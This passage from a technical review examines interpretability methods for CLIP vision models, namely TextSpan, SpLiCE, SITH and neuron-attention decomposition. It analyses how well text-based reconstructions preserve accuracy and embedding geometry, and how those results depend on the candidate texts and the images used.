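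Testing on other datasets addresses the problem of irrelevant properties if those datasets require different properties. For example, a set of street scenes from different countries would test whether the bases preserve what the geolocation heads contribute. Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their text reconstructions and measured accuracy on ImageNet and three narrower datasets. They also report accuracy with all the heads of that layer set to zero, an important baseline because the other layers can still classify many images. Like Gandelsman and colleagues, they report the effect on classification as accuracy, not as agreement or divergence.

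Narrow datasets, however, test few directions. Oxford Pets, one of the three, has 37 breeds of cats and dogs, so its class scores depend on at most 36 directions. Good results on several such datasets are convincing only if the datasets together cover much of what the heads can represent.

### Reconstructing CLIP-ResNet from principal components

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) does use principal components, in a test on CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. A ResNet sets all negative values to zero after each residual addition, so its output is not a simple sum over layers. The encoder's last step can still be split up. In that step, an attention layer combines the vectors from all image locations into one embedding, and each entry of those vectors is the activation of one "neuron" at one location.

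Bu and Gandelsman split the embedding into contributions from every pair of a neuron $n$ and an attention head $h$. Writing $z_i^n(I)$ for the neuron's activation at location $i$ and $a_i^h(I)$ for the attention that the head pays to that location, the contribution is

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\Big)\, w^{n,h}.$$

The part in brackets is a single number that depends on the image. The vector $w^{n,h}$ is a row of the head's weight matrix and is the same for every image.

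They computed principal components from 1,000 images in ImageNet's test set, replaced the contributions with reconstructions from those components, and measured accuracy on the separate validation set. They did this for neuron-head pairs and for whole neurons, where a neuron's contribution is the sum over all heads. The results for two model sizes were as follows.

| Reconstruction | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
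|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Neuron-head pairs, 1 component | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Neurons, 1 component | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Neurons, 2 components | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Neurons, 3 components | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Neurons, 4 components | 70.0% | not reported |

Every contribution of a neuron-head pair is a multiple of the same vector $w^{n,h}$, so the formula guarantees that one direction is enough for the pair, though Bu and Gandelsman present this as a finding. The perfect score confirms that the calculation works, but we learn nothing new about the model from it. This is the extreme case of the problem with using 60 texts in a 64-dimensional space, because here the number of directions equals the dimension.

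The results for whole neurons are more informative. RN50x16 has 48 heads in its attention layer, so a neuron's contributions can vary in up to 48 dimensions, and a random one of these directions would capture about 2% of the variance. Yet keeping one principal component per neuron brings accuracy within 3.8 points of the original, and keeping four brings it within 0.7. This suggests that most of what matters for classification lies in very few of the available directions. The warning about errors that cancel also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because the model has thousands of neurons.

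These reconstructions don't use texts. Bu and Gandelsman also approximated the direction of each neuron-head pair by a weighted sum of word embeddings, selected with orthogonal matching pursuit from the 30,000 most common English words. With 64 words per direction, accuracy was higher than their baseline for whole neurons. In their earlier study of neurons in vision transformers, Gandelsman and colleagues also reduced each neuron's effect to one direction and rebuilt it from texts, but they needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy.

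One direction takes 64 or 128 texts, while 60 are enough for a head whose output fills 64 dimensions. The models and the pools differ, but the main reason is probably TextSpan's initial projection. Matching pursuit on full embeddings builds the target from whole text vectors, so it needs more texts to cancel whatever the others add in unwanted directions.

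## How well the geometry of the embeddings is preserved

Geometric measures compare the rebuilt vectors directly with the originals, without using labels or class names. They can detect errors that classification accuracy misses, because an approximation could classify ImageNet well and still change which photographs have similar embeddings. SpLiCE and SITH both rebuild vectors from weighted words and phrases, and both do much worse on geometric measures than on accuracy.

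### Measures of closeness

Explained variance, the share of a head's variation that its text basis captures, describes a whole collection of vectors. Cosine similarity compares a single vector $v$ with its reconstruction $r$. It ignores length, so we can choose whichever multiple of $r$ comes closest to $v$. The error that remains is

$$\min_a \lVert v - a r \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 \,(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

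A cosine overstates how much of a vector its reconstruction explains, because even with the best scaling, the explained share of the vector's squared length is the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.6 therefore explains only 36%, and explaining 90% requires a cosine of about 0.95. When the reconstruction is a projection, explained variance is the average of the squared cosines, weighted by the squared lengths of the original vectors (with the head's average subtracted).

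Neither measure considers how images relate to each other. To test that, we can compute the cosine between every pair of original embeddings and between every pair of reconstructions, then correlate the two sets of numbers. We can also check whether each image keeps its nearest neighbours. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images most similar to image $i$, and $\hat{N}_k(i)$ is the same set computed from the reconstructions, the overlap for $n$ images is

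$$O_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap \hat{N}_k(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that every neighbour survives, while unrelated vectors would score about $k/(n-1)$.

A method can keep each embedding's cosine similarity to the original high without preserving its nearest neighbours, or the reverse. Replacing every embedding with the average of all of them removes all information about which were neighbours, but the cosines can stay fairly high because CLIP's image embeddings point in similar directions. Rotating all the embeddings together lowers the cosines but leaves every embedding's neighbours unchanged.

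### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space, even though training pulls each image towards its own text. *Mind the Gap* (2022) named this the modality gap. According to that paper, each encoder confines its outputs to a narrow cone even when its weights are random, and contrastive training preserves the separation.

The causes of the modality gap are disputed. Fahim, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found that the contrastive loss creates a gap even when both encoders process the same kind of data. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), a gap emerged in models that started training without one, and only a few embedding dimensions drove it. That paper uses a common measure of the gap, the distance between the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and the average text embedding $\mu_{\text{txt}}$.

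We can estimate the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding from the similarities that Bhalla and colleagues report for MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The average cosine is around 0.3 between two images or two captions, and around 0 between an image and a caption. For a large group of unit vectors, the average pairwise cosine is the squared length of the group's mean. Each mean therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{0.3} = 0.55$, the two means are roughly perpendicular, and the distance between them is about $\sqrt{0.3 + 0.3} = 0.77$.

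About 30% of an image embedding's squared length is a component that all images share, and texts contain little of it, which limits how well they can reconstruct the embedding. If every text were exactly perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{img}}$, no combination of texts could reach a cosine above $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$ with the image embedding. The shared component also makes cosines hard to interpret, since returning $\mu_{\text{img}}$ for every image would give an average cosine of 0.55.

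SpLiCE deals with the gap by mean-centring. It subtracts $\mu_{\text{img}}$, estimated on MSCOCO, from each image embedding, subtracts the average concept embedding from each concept, and rescales the results to length 1. The average cosines within and between the two groups are then about zero. To return to ordinary CLIP embeddings, SpLiCE adds $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to the reconstruction and rescales again. Gentile and colleagues use the same procedure for SITH, with an image mean from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images.

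Adding the mean back is important. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that two earlier methods of narrowing the modality gap in trained models, shifting embeddings and deleting dimensions, could make the models worse at their tasks. SpLiCE closes the gap only while it chooses concepts. To check that centring discards nothing important, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general.

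However, subtracting means aligns only the centres of the image and text embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites Levi and Gilboa's finding that the two lie on distinct ellipsoidal shells. A shift cannot make shells of different shapes coincide, so centred text embeddings may still fit image embeddings badly.

A cosine also means something different before and after the mean $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is added back. The table below uses the MSCOCO figures and assumes that $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is perpendicular to both the centred embedding and its reconstruction.

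| Cosine of centred vectors | Squared length unexplained | Cosine after adding the mean back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.85 |

The mean alone scores 0.55, so a reconstruction with a centred cosine below about 0.39 is further from the original embedding than it would be if SpLiCE had used no words.

The gap is less of a problem for TextSpan because its selection rule uses variance, which is unaffected by whatever all images share, and its coefficients can be negative.

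### SpLiCE: rebuilding image embeddings from words

Let $z$ be a centred image embedding and $C$ a matrix whose columns are the centred concepts. SpLiCE finds the weights

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the error. The second penalizes the sum of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ keeps fewer concepts, and values around 0.2 to 0.3 typically kept 5 to 20 of the vocabulary's 15,000.

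The weights must be non-negative because a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret and doesn't, for instance, stand for the opposite concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that 71 pairs of concepts and antonyms had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas true opposites would have −1. A word and the same word preceded by "not" had a cosine similarity of 0.61 even after centring. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the chosen concepts then matched human captions less well.

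Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE mainly on OpenCLIP's ViT-B-32, which has a 512-dimensional joint space. They compared the zero-shot accuracy of reconstructed and original embeddings on several datasets.

| Dataset | Concepts per image | Original CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 20–35 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 92% | 83% |
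| CIFAR100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| MIT States | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy drops by zero to nine percentage points. With 512, it is at least as high as the original, but this case is trivial because there are as many concepts as dimensions. It remains trivial even though the weights must be non-negative. The centred concepts sum to zero before rescaling, so a positive mix of the others can replace the negative of any concept. If the vocabulary spans the space, non-negative combinations of at most 512 concepts can therefore produce every vector in it.

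On some tests, SpLiCE reconstructions from only three or four concepts can do about as well as the original CLIP embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the original embeddings and then tested them on the reconstructions. On CIFAR100, the score was 0.97 with the originals, 0.97 with 117 concepts and 0.96 with 3. On MIT States, it was 0.883 with both the originals and 4 concepts. Because the CIFAR100 score barely changes between 3 and 117 concepts, it can't be used to tell a crude approximation from a close one.

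The cosines, which Bhalla and colleagues plot against the number of concepts, were much less favourable. On this measure, the word vocabulary often did no better than 15,000 random vectors, although it gave much higher zero-shot accuracy. It also gave higher accuracy than a dictionary they had optimised directly for reconstruction.

Random vectors are a surprisingly strong baseline here because the method can search through so many of them. The best match among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.18 with any given target, which accounts for 3% of the target's squared length. Each further pick in a greedy search would account for a little under 3% of the remainder. By this rough calculation, 20 vectors account for about 40% of the squared length, so the cosine between the reconstruction and the target is a little over 0.6. Twenty random vectors chosen without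 a search would account for only 4%.

Part of SpLiCE's error also comes from the penalty rather than the words. At the solution, every selected concept has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with the remainder, so the same concepts could fit the embedding better with other weights. Suppose an embedding has inner products of 0.5 and 0.3 with two perpendicular concepts, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. SpLiCE assigns them weights of 0.25 and 0.05, which gives a cosine of 0.55 and leaves 70% of the squared length unexplained. Refitting the weights without the penalty raises the cosine to 0.58 and reduces the unexplained share to 66%.

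### SITH: rebuilding the directions a head can write

SITH applies the same idea to a head's weights. Gentile and colleagues split the head's value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ by singular value decomposition, so that the head turns a token $x$ into

$$x\,W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i \,\langle x, u_i \rangle\, v_i .$$

The head projects each token onto each left singular vector $u_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs it along the matching right singular vector $v_i$. The attention pattern then determines how much of each token's output reaches the class token. ViT-L-14 has 1,024 of these pairs of singular vectors per layer, or 4,096 in the last four layers.

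To find words for a vector $v_i$, SITH applies CLIP's final normalisation and projection, centres the result, and approximates it with $K$ phrases from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts. Gentile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the phrases:

- **Top-k** takes the $K$ concepts with the highest cosine similarity to the vector.
- **NNOMP** (non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit) runs orthogonal matching pursuit, with its least-squares refit after each pick, but allows no negative weights.
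- **COMP** (coherent orthogonal matching pursuit) works like NNOMP but gives a bonus to concepts that resemble those already chosen.

If $\rho$ is the remainder, $S$ the set of concepts chosen so far and $\gamma_i$ the vector of a candidate, COMP picks the candidate with the highest

$$\langle \rho, \gamma_i \rangle + \lambda \,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \langle \gamma_i, \gamma_j \rangle .$$

$\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and setting it to zero gives NNOMP. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and COMP has already chosen a few shades of red. A winter phrase has an inner product of 0.15 with the remainder and an average similarity of 0 to the reds, so it scores 0.15. Another shade of red has an inner product of 0.02 but an average similarity of 0.6 to the reds, so it scores 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.20, and COMP chooses it. The effect grows as the search continues, because the remainder shrinks while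 the bonus does not.

Gentile and colleagues compared the methods on cosine fidelity and on the 1-to-5 coherence rating, which GPT-5-mini assigned. They used $K$ = 5, 10, 20 and 50, and for COMP they also used $\lambda$ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They plotted the scores and describe those for the last layer (layer 23, counting from 0) as follows.

| Method | Cosine fidelity | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|
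| Top-k | Poor, with little improvement as $K$ grows | High |
| NNOMP | Strong | Low, even at $K = 5$ |
| COMP | Close to the originals | High |

No method reproduced all the singular vectors perfectly, even with 50 concepts. The pattern was the same in layers 20 to 22, but both scores were lower in earlier layers.

Top-k improves little as concepts are added because its picks are often near-synonyms, and another word for red adds almost nothing. NNOMP's picks can instead seem unrelated, since what remains after "red" may look like a mixture of different things. COMP's ratings call for some caution because it selects similar concepts and the language model then gives similar concepts higher ratings. If a singular vector mixed red with winter, COMP could return a coherent but incomplete list of reds.

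### What the published weights imply

Gentile and colleagues also list the COMP weights for a few singular vectors, and these weights put limits on the cosine between each vector and its reconstruction. A least-squares fit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the reconstruction, so for a target of length 1, the cosine equals the length of the reconstruction before rescaling. That length is at most the sum of the weights, because each concept vector has length 1. It is also at least the square root of the sum of the squared weights if no two of the concepts have a negative cosine, which is likely for lists this coherent.

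| Singular vector | Examples of its five concepts | Possible cosine | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8, first | "pink red", "scarlet reds" | 0.43–0.91 | 18–81% |
| Layer 20, head 4, first | "two girls", "comedy duos" | 0.42–0.94 | 12–82% |
| Layer 21, head 11, fourth | "ocean beach", "surf culture" | 0.24–0.49 | 76–94% |

The full list for the layer 21 vector is "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". These five concepts explain at most a quarter of the vector's squared length, so the obvious label for this direction, the Californian coast, may well be correct but is incomplete.

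These limits apply in the centred joint space. For the published fidelity scores, Gentile and colleagues also map each reconstruction back into the residual stream before comparing it with the original. The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the joint space only 768, so the final projection discards 256 dimensions that no text can recover. A singular vector pointing in a random direction would lose a quarter of its squared length this way, and even a perfect description of it would have a cosine of only about 0.87. The real loss could be smaller, since training may have aligned the heads with the projection. This loss lowers the fidelity score but is not caused by the texts.

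Singular vectors are also harder to interpret because the head writes $-v_i$ when $\langle x, u_i \rangle$ is negative. SITH's list describes only $v_i$, and SpLiCE's results for antonyms suggest that we can't get the meaning of $-v_i$ by negating the words. The list for a "red" direction therefore doesn't describe what the head adds when it writes in the opposite direction.

### Replacing the singular vectors of layer 23

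To test whether the reconstruction errors affect performance, Gentile and colleagues replaced the right singular vectors of all 16 heads in layer 23 with their text-based reconstructions. They left the $u_i$ and $\sigma_i$ unchanged, so the heads read the same information with the same strength but wrote it in slightly different directions. They describe the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, Stanford Cars, Flowers 102 and Oxford Pets as negligible. The lower baseline is the accuracy with every head in the layer set to zero.

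How much this proves depends on the distance to the floor. A natural way to express the result is the share of the layer's effect that survives:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{zero}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{zero}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Suppose the original model scores 75% and the model without the layer's heads 70%. If the text version scores 74.5%, it has recovered 90% of the layer's effect. If it scores 72.5%, it has recovered only half, although a drop of 2.5 points might still look small.

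Zeroing is also a lenient floor, because it removes the constant part of each head's contribution along with the part that depends on the image. Removing the constant can shift the class scores in the same way for every image, so a reconstruction could restore some accuracy just by bringing back a reasonable constant. Mean-ablation would give a stricter floor because it keeps the constant part.

### Why accuracy survives a poor reconstruction

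Bhalla and colleagues believe that CLIP embeddings contain non-semantic "noise" as well as meaning. The words in their decomposition capture only the meaning, so cosine similarity is poor while tasks that depend on meaning still work. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of singular vectors.

For SITH, the gap between cosine and accuracy has a simpler explanation. The replacement test changes only one layer, and the three other late layers whose heads contribute directly to the output may classify most images correctly regardless of what layer 23 writes. This can't explain SpLiCE's results, because SpLiCE replaces the entire embedding and leaves no original component that could classify the images. The gap therefore seems to be real, at least for whole embeddings.

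SpLiCE's comparison with random vectors also supports part of Bhalla and colleagues' explanation. At similar cosines, words preserved much more accuracy than random vectors did, so the part of the embedding that words capture must be unusually relevant to the classes.

The rest is not necessarily noise. Zero-shot classification compares images with texts, so it depends on whatever in the embedding resembles a text. Words are likely to preserve that part, especially when they are close to the class names. Many ImageNet classes are species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. The explanation that the rest is "non-semantic" is true by definition if the term just means whatever the available words miss.

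Two of their other results suggest that the missing part contains more than noise. When the task was to find the right image for a caption, a dictionary of words worked best with few concepts, but a dictionary learned from images was slightly better with more than 30. So some information that helps match images with captions was easier to express with unnamed directions. The boundary between semantic and non-semantic content is also unclear. Bhalla and colleagues give camera orientation and lighting as examples of non-semantic factors, yet SpLiCE described one photograph with "macro shot" and another with "blackandwhite bw".

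Errors can also be harmless for purely geometric reasons. A single direction in the 768-dimensional joint space decides between two classes, and an error in a random direction has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along that deciding direction. If a rebuilt singular vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the original and its error is random, the head still writes 60% of the original signal and adds very little interference to any particular comparison, even if the missing part is meaningful.

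One could separate these explanations by replacing each singular vector in layer 23 with a random vector that has the same cosine with the original as the text version does. If accuracy stayed as high, the test would provide little evidence about the texts. If it fell towards the floor, the texts must preserve something that matters for classification. Repeating the comparison with all four late layers replaced at once, and the other components averaged as in the TextSpan test, would keep intact layers from masking the damage. Nearest-neighbour overlap between images would show whether the missing part matters for comparisons without text.

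## How the results depend on the candidate texts and the images

The texts that TextSpan lists for a head depend on the candidate pool and the images as well as on the head. SITH analyses a head without running images through it, but its labels also depend on a candidate pool.

### Where TextSpan's sentences came from

Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to explain a photograph by listing generic image characteristics. They requested short phrases, each giving one characteristic, that covered as many categories as possible without being too specific, and gave six examples, including "An image with cold green tones" and "A photo that presents anger". They then looked for patterns in the results and manually prompted it for more sentences of the same kinds, such as more colours and letters. This process produced 3,498 sentences.

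This process affects the lists that TextSpan returns. Another of the six examples in the prompt, "Wildlife in their natural habitat", is the fifth text for head 15 of layer 21, so a phrase the researchers supplied became part of a head's description. The first text for head 3 of layer 20 is "Intrica wood carvingte", presumably a corrupted "Intricate wood carving". TextSpan compares only vectors, so it can select a garbled text.

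### Does the enriched pool make heads look specialised?

Adding sentences for chosen patterns may make the labelling circular, depending on what "initial result" means. If it means ChatGPT's first list, the pool is uneven but the labelling isn't circular. If it means the first labels from TextSpan, the researchers added colour sentences because some heads already seemed to handle colours, and the extra sentences then made those heads look even more like colour heads.

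An uneven pool can bias the labels toward or away from a topic. Suppose a head responds equally to places and to weather, and the sentence scores for both topics follow the same normal distribution. If the pool has 200 sentences about places and 10 about weather, the highest-scoring place sentence will typically be 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-scoring weather sentence only 1.5. TextSpan would usually pick a place sentence first because the pool contains more of them.

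At least 19 of the 32 heads in layers 20 and 21 have a sentence that names a real place among their first five texts. These heads may respond to geography, or the candidate pool may simply contain many sentences that name places.

Enrichment also affects how coherent a list can be. The first five texts for head 8 of layer 22 can all be about letters only because the pool contains at least five such sentences. With only one, the list would have continued with four other subjects, and the head might have seemed to have no clear role. Gaps in the pool could also explain why some heads seem incoherent, such as head 5 of layer 20, whose list includes "an image of samoa", "A photo with the letter K" and "Serendipitous discovery". Gandelsman and colleagues give this as one of three possible reasons for such lists. The others are that the head has no coherent property, or that it has one only in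 combination with other heads.

But enrichment can't explain why the lists differ between heads, because every head's list is drawn from the same pool. Across the 16 heads of layer 21, the first five texts include only one letter sentence in total. The contrast with head 8 of layer 22 must come from the heads themselves. Differences between lists are therefore better evidence of specialisation than the coherence of any single list.

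### Four pools compared on ImageNet

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with four pools and measured ImageNet accuracy with the resulting bases.

| Pool | Candidates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT, with extra sentences for some patterns |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in Google's Trillion Word Corpus |
| Random vectors | 3,498 | Draws from a Gaussian distribution |
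| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class |

In the accuracy tests, the general descriptions gave higher accuracy than the words and the random vectors at every basis size. The class-specific descriptions did better than the general ones with small bases, but not at $m = 60$.

Pool size can't explain why general descriptions beat common words, because the two pools are equally large, but they differ in content and form. Many of the most frequent English words, such as "the" and "of", describe nothing visible. CLIP also learned from captions, so a sentence that sounds like a caption may get a more useful embedding than a single word, regardless of its subject. One could separate the two effects by placing every word in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", which changes the form but not the content.

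The class-specific pool is about eight times larger than the general one, its sentences describe the classes on which the test measures accuracy, and those sentences came from a different prompt.

Having more candidate texts should by itself increase the variance explained. If the candidates were random directions in a head's 64-dimensional output space, the best of 3,498 would explain about 19% of the variance along any given direction, such as the first principal component, and the best of 28,767 would explain about 24%. With ten texts chosen per head, similar gains at each choice could add up to a visible difference.

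The sentences' relevance to the classes probably helps too. ChatGPT was prompted to give characteristics true of almost all images of a class, without naming the class. Such sentences are likely to point in directions that distinguish the class from others, which helps on the accuracy test. The same pool might have no advantage on a dataset of street scenes.

The wording of the second prompt may also affect the results, since its example phrases steer ChatGPT towards textures, locations, artistic styles, numbers of objects, colour palettes, camera positions and seasons. These categories overlap with the roles that Gandelsman and colleagues assign to heads.

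Repeatedly drawing 3,498 sentences at random from the pool of 28,767 would isolate the effect of size. If these samples did as well as the whole pool, size would not explain the pool's advantage, but if they did no better than the general descriptions, size would explain nearly all of it. One could separate the effect of relevance from that of wording by using the same prompt to generate sentences for the classes of an unrelated dataset, then testing those sentences on ImageNet.

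### SITH with four vocabularies

Gentile and colleagues compared much larger pools. They approximated the singular vectors of the last four layers of ViT-L-14 using texts from four sources, and averaged the cosine similarity between the originals and the reconstructions. The last column of the table gives a calculated baseline, which is the cosine similarity expected from the single best match in a pool of the same number of random 768-dimensional vectors.

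| Pool | Candidates | Content | Best match among random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | Image descriptions from ChatGPT | 0.12 |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Frequent one- and two-word terms from the captions of LAION-400M | 0.14 |
| WordNet | 153,000 | A lexical database of English | 0.16 |
| ConceptNet | 1.35 million | Words and phrases in many languages | 0.17 |

ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with all three selection methods (top-k, NNOMP and COMP) and with 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts per vector. Gentile and colleagues plotted the average fidelities on an axis marked from 0.1 to 0.6 but did not list the values. Even a cosine of 0.6 leaves most of a vector's squared length unexplained, so ConceptNet's more than one million concepts are far from covering what the heads can output.

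The result is consistent across methods, but it doesn't show that ConceptNet's concepts are better suited to CLIP, because the size of the pool could also contribute. With random vectors, going from 3,498 to 1.35 million would double the share of squared length that the first pick explains, from 1.5% to 3%. Real text embeddings are not random, so these figures are only a guide to how much size could matter. A fair comparison would draw equally large samples from all four pools. Terms in languages that CLIP's text encoder handles badly also have embeddings, so they enlarge the search without necessarily adding usable descriptions.

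Gentile and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to size, which is that TextSpan's sentences tend to summarise a whole scene, whereas a singular vector often represents a narrow attribute, such as one colour. Gandelsman and colleagues, however, found that sentences worked better than single words for whole heads. Both findings could hold if the best kind of text depends on what is being decomposed, but the studies also used different measures, one accuracy and the other cosine similarity. Gentile and colleagues did run TextSpan with ConceptNet, but only to judge how well its texts matched images.

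### What filtering removes

People who build a pool of candidate texts often remove near-duplicates. SpLiCE's vocabulary excludes terms whose cosine similarity to another term is above 0.9, which according to Gentile and colleagues loses distinctions such as "cherry red" versus "scarlet red". The loss can be larger than a similarity of 0.9 suggests. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, the component of one perpendicular to the other has a squared length of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Removing one of them can therefore leave up to 19% of its squared length that the remaining terms can't represent.

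However, filtering makes readers less likely to read too much into which text appears on the list. When a pool contains ten shades of red, small differences in the vectors determine which shade appears.

Gentile and colleagues also criticise the TextSpan and SpLiCE pools for excluding unsafe content. Gandelsman and colleagues describe no such filter, but a list of general image characteristics from ChatGPT would probably contain little sexual or violent material. If a direction in CLIP represents nudity and the pool has no word for it, the method has to use the nearest available terms, perhaps ones about skin or swimming. The resulting label could seem plausible but hide what the direction represents.

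ConceptNet keeps these terms, and Gentile and colleagues used them to find and suppress singular vectors with unsafe labels. Suppressing these vectors slightly increased how often an unsafe query returned the matching safe item among the first ten results, from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries and from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries. The experiment shows that an unfiltered pool makes such a search possible, but not that the labels identified most of what CLIP encodes about unsafe content.

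### The cost of a very large pool

ConceptNet also contains many strange phrases, and SITH often selects them. One of the directions that head 0 of layer 23 reads from its input has the summary "plastic". Its five concepts and their weights are:

- "knittabilities" (0.20)
- "wood and plastic" (0.19)
- "credit plastic" (0.18)
- "plastic art" (0.14)
- "plastic furniture" (0.13)

"Plastic" is a reasonable summary of four of them, but the concept with the largest weight has no obvious connection to plastic. The same is true of a direction in head 2 of layer 22 summarised as "backyard", whose largest weight is on "balcony bra". Other lists for head 0 of layer 23 include "nanotherapeutics" under "glass" and "uncensorship" under "paper".

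A likely reason is that such strings were rare or absent in CLIP's training data, so the vectors its text encoder assigns them may have little to do with their meaning. With more than a million candidates, some will match a target by accident. COMP prefers concepts that resemble those already chosen, but this has no effect on the first pick. It can also fail to exclude a strange phrase from later picks if the encoder places that phrase close to ordinary ones.

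The comparison of pools measured only fidelity, so it doesn't show how much using ConceptNet reduces readability. The coherence ratings that Gentile and colleagues collected elsewhere compare selection methods, not pools. A smaller vocabulary might lower the cosines but produce labels that people could interpret more reliably.

### Which properties a set of images can reveal

Because TextSpan selects for variation, it can't find a property that is the same in every image, and it is unlikely to find a rare one. Suppose a head adds a vector of length $a$ whenever an image has some property, and a share $p$ of the images has it. The variance along that direction is

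$$a^2\,p\,(1-p).$$

If half the images have the property, the variance is $0.25a^2$. If only one ImageNet class has it, the fraction $p$ of images with the property is 0.001 and the variance is about $0.001a^2$, roughly 250 times smaller. The rare property would need a vector about 16 times as long to score as highly. A head that detects a rare medical condition would therefore get a label for whatever else it does on ordinary photographs.

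This is the main objection that Gentile and colleagues raise against methods based on a model's activations. They argue that a head could get the wrong label just because the images lack certain concepts, but they present this as a possible bias and do not demonstrate a case. They report that for many heads, TextSpan's labels match the concepts of the leading singular vectors, which SITH derives from the weights. For those heads, the choice of ImageNet does not seem to have produced a wrong label.

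SITH is limited in a different way because a large singular value can belong to something that rarely occurs in real images. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that how much a head writes along a direction also depends on the head's input and attention pattern.

SITH also depends partly on image data, because it subtracts an image mean computed on CC12M from every projected singular vector. This can have a sizeable effect. The MSCOCO similarities imply a squared length of 0.3 for such a mean. If a projected singular vector of length 1 is perpendicular to a mean of that size, the negative of the mean makes up $0.3/1.3 = 23\%$ of the vector's squared length after the subtraction, and SITH has to find words for that part too.

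### How stable are heads across datasets?

Basile and colleagues measured how much each head's principal components change when the images change. They computed the components on ImageNet and on 13 other collections, including photographs of cars, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, sketches and random noise.

Their measure first finds the pair of components, one from each dataset, with the highest cosine similarity. It sets that pair aside, finds the best pair among the rest, and continues until one dataset has no components left. If the $n$th pair has cosine $\cos\theta_n$ and its two components have strengths $a_n$ and $b_n$ (their singular values), the pair's score is $s_n = a_n b_n \cos\theta_n$. The overall similarity is

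$$\text{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}},$$

where $w_n$ and $w'_n$ are the strengths of the $n$th strongest component in each dataset. Identical components with identical strengths give a similarity of 1.

The measure is sensitive to the order of the components as well as their directions. Suppose a head varies along a colour axis and a shape axis. On one dataset the strengths are 2 for colour and 1 for shape, and on another they are 1 and 2. Both pairs have a cosine of 1 and a score of 2, so the similarity is $\sqrt{8/17} = 0.69$, even though the head uses the same two directions on both datasets. Because the strongest direction tends to determine the first text, the measure is better suited to judging whether a short list of texts would change than whether the overall space is stable.

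Low cosines should also be compared with a baseline, because in a head's roughly 64 output dimensions, even a random set of axes would usually include one with a cosine of about 0.3 to any given component. The random-noise images provide a partial check on this.

In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the heads in the first layers were almost identical across datasets, and similarity decreased with depth. The datasets most similar to ImageNet were those that share classes with it or contain generic images, such as SUN397 (scenes) and ImageNet-Sketch. In the last layers, only a few heads per dataset stood out as similar, though Basile and colleagues show the values for individual heads only as a heat map. TextSpan's labels describe heads in these last layers, so they depend most on stability where there is the least evidence for it.

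Basile and colleagues also averaged each dataset's similarity to ImageNet over all heads, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the models' averages. This means that the models largely agree on which datasets resemble ImageNet. It does not show that the heads are stable, because the correlation would be just as high if every head changed greatly from one dataset to the next, as long as the datasets kept the same order.

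The choice of images affects some heads more than others. Head 7 of layer 22, which has texts about seasons, had similar components on ImageNet and on several datasets with outdoor scenery, including satellite images. Head 11 of the same layer, whose first text is "A charcoal gray color", had very different components on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains greyscale drawings of the same classes. Colours hardly vary in these drawings, so TextSpan would have had difficulty finding a colour label for this head if Gandelsman and colleagues had used sketches.

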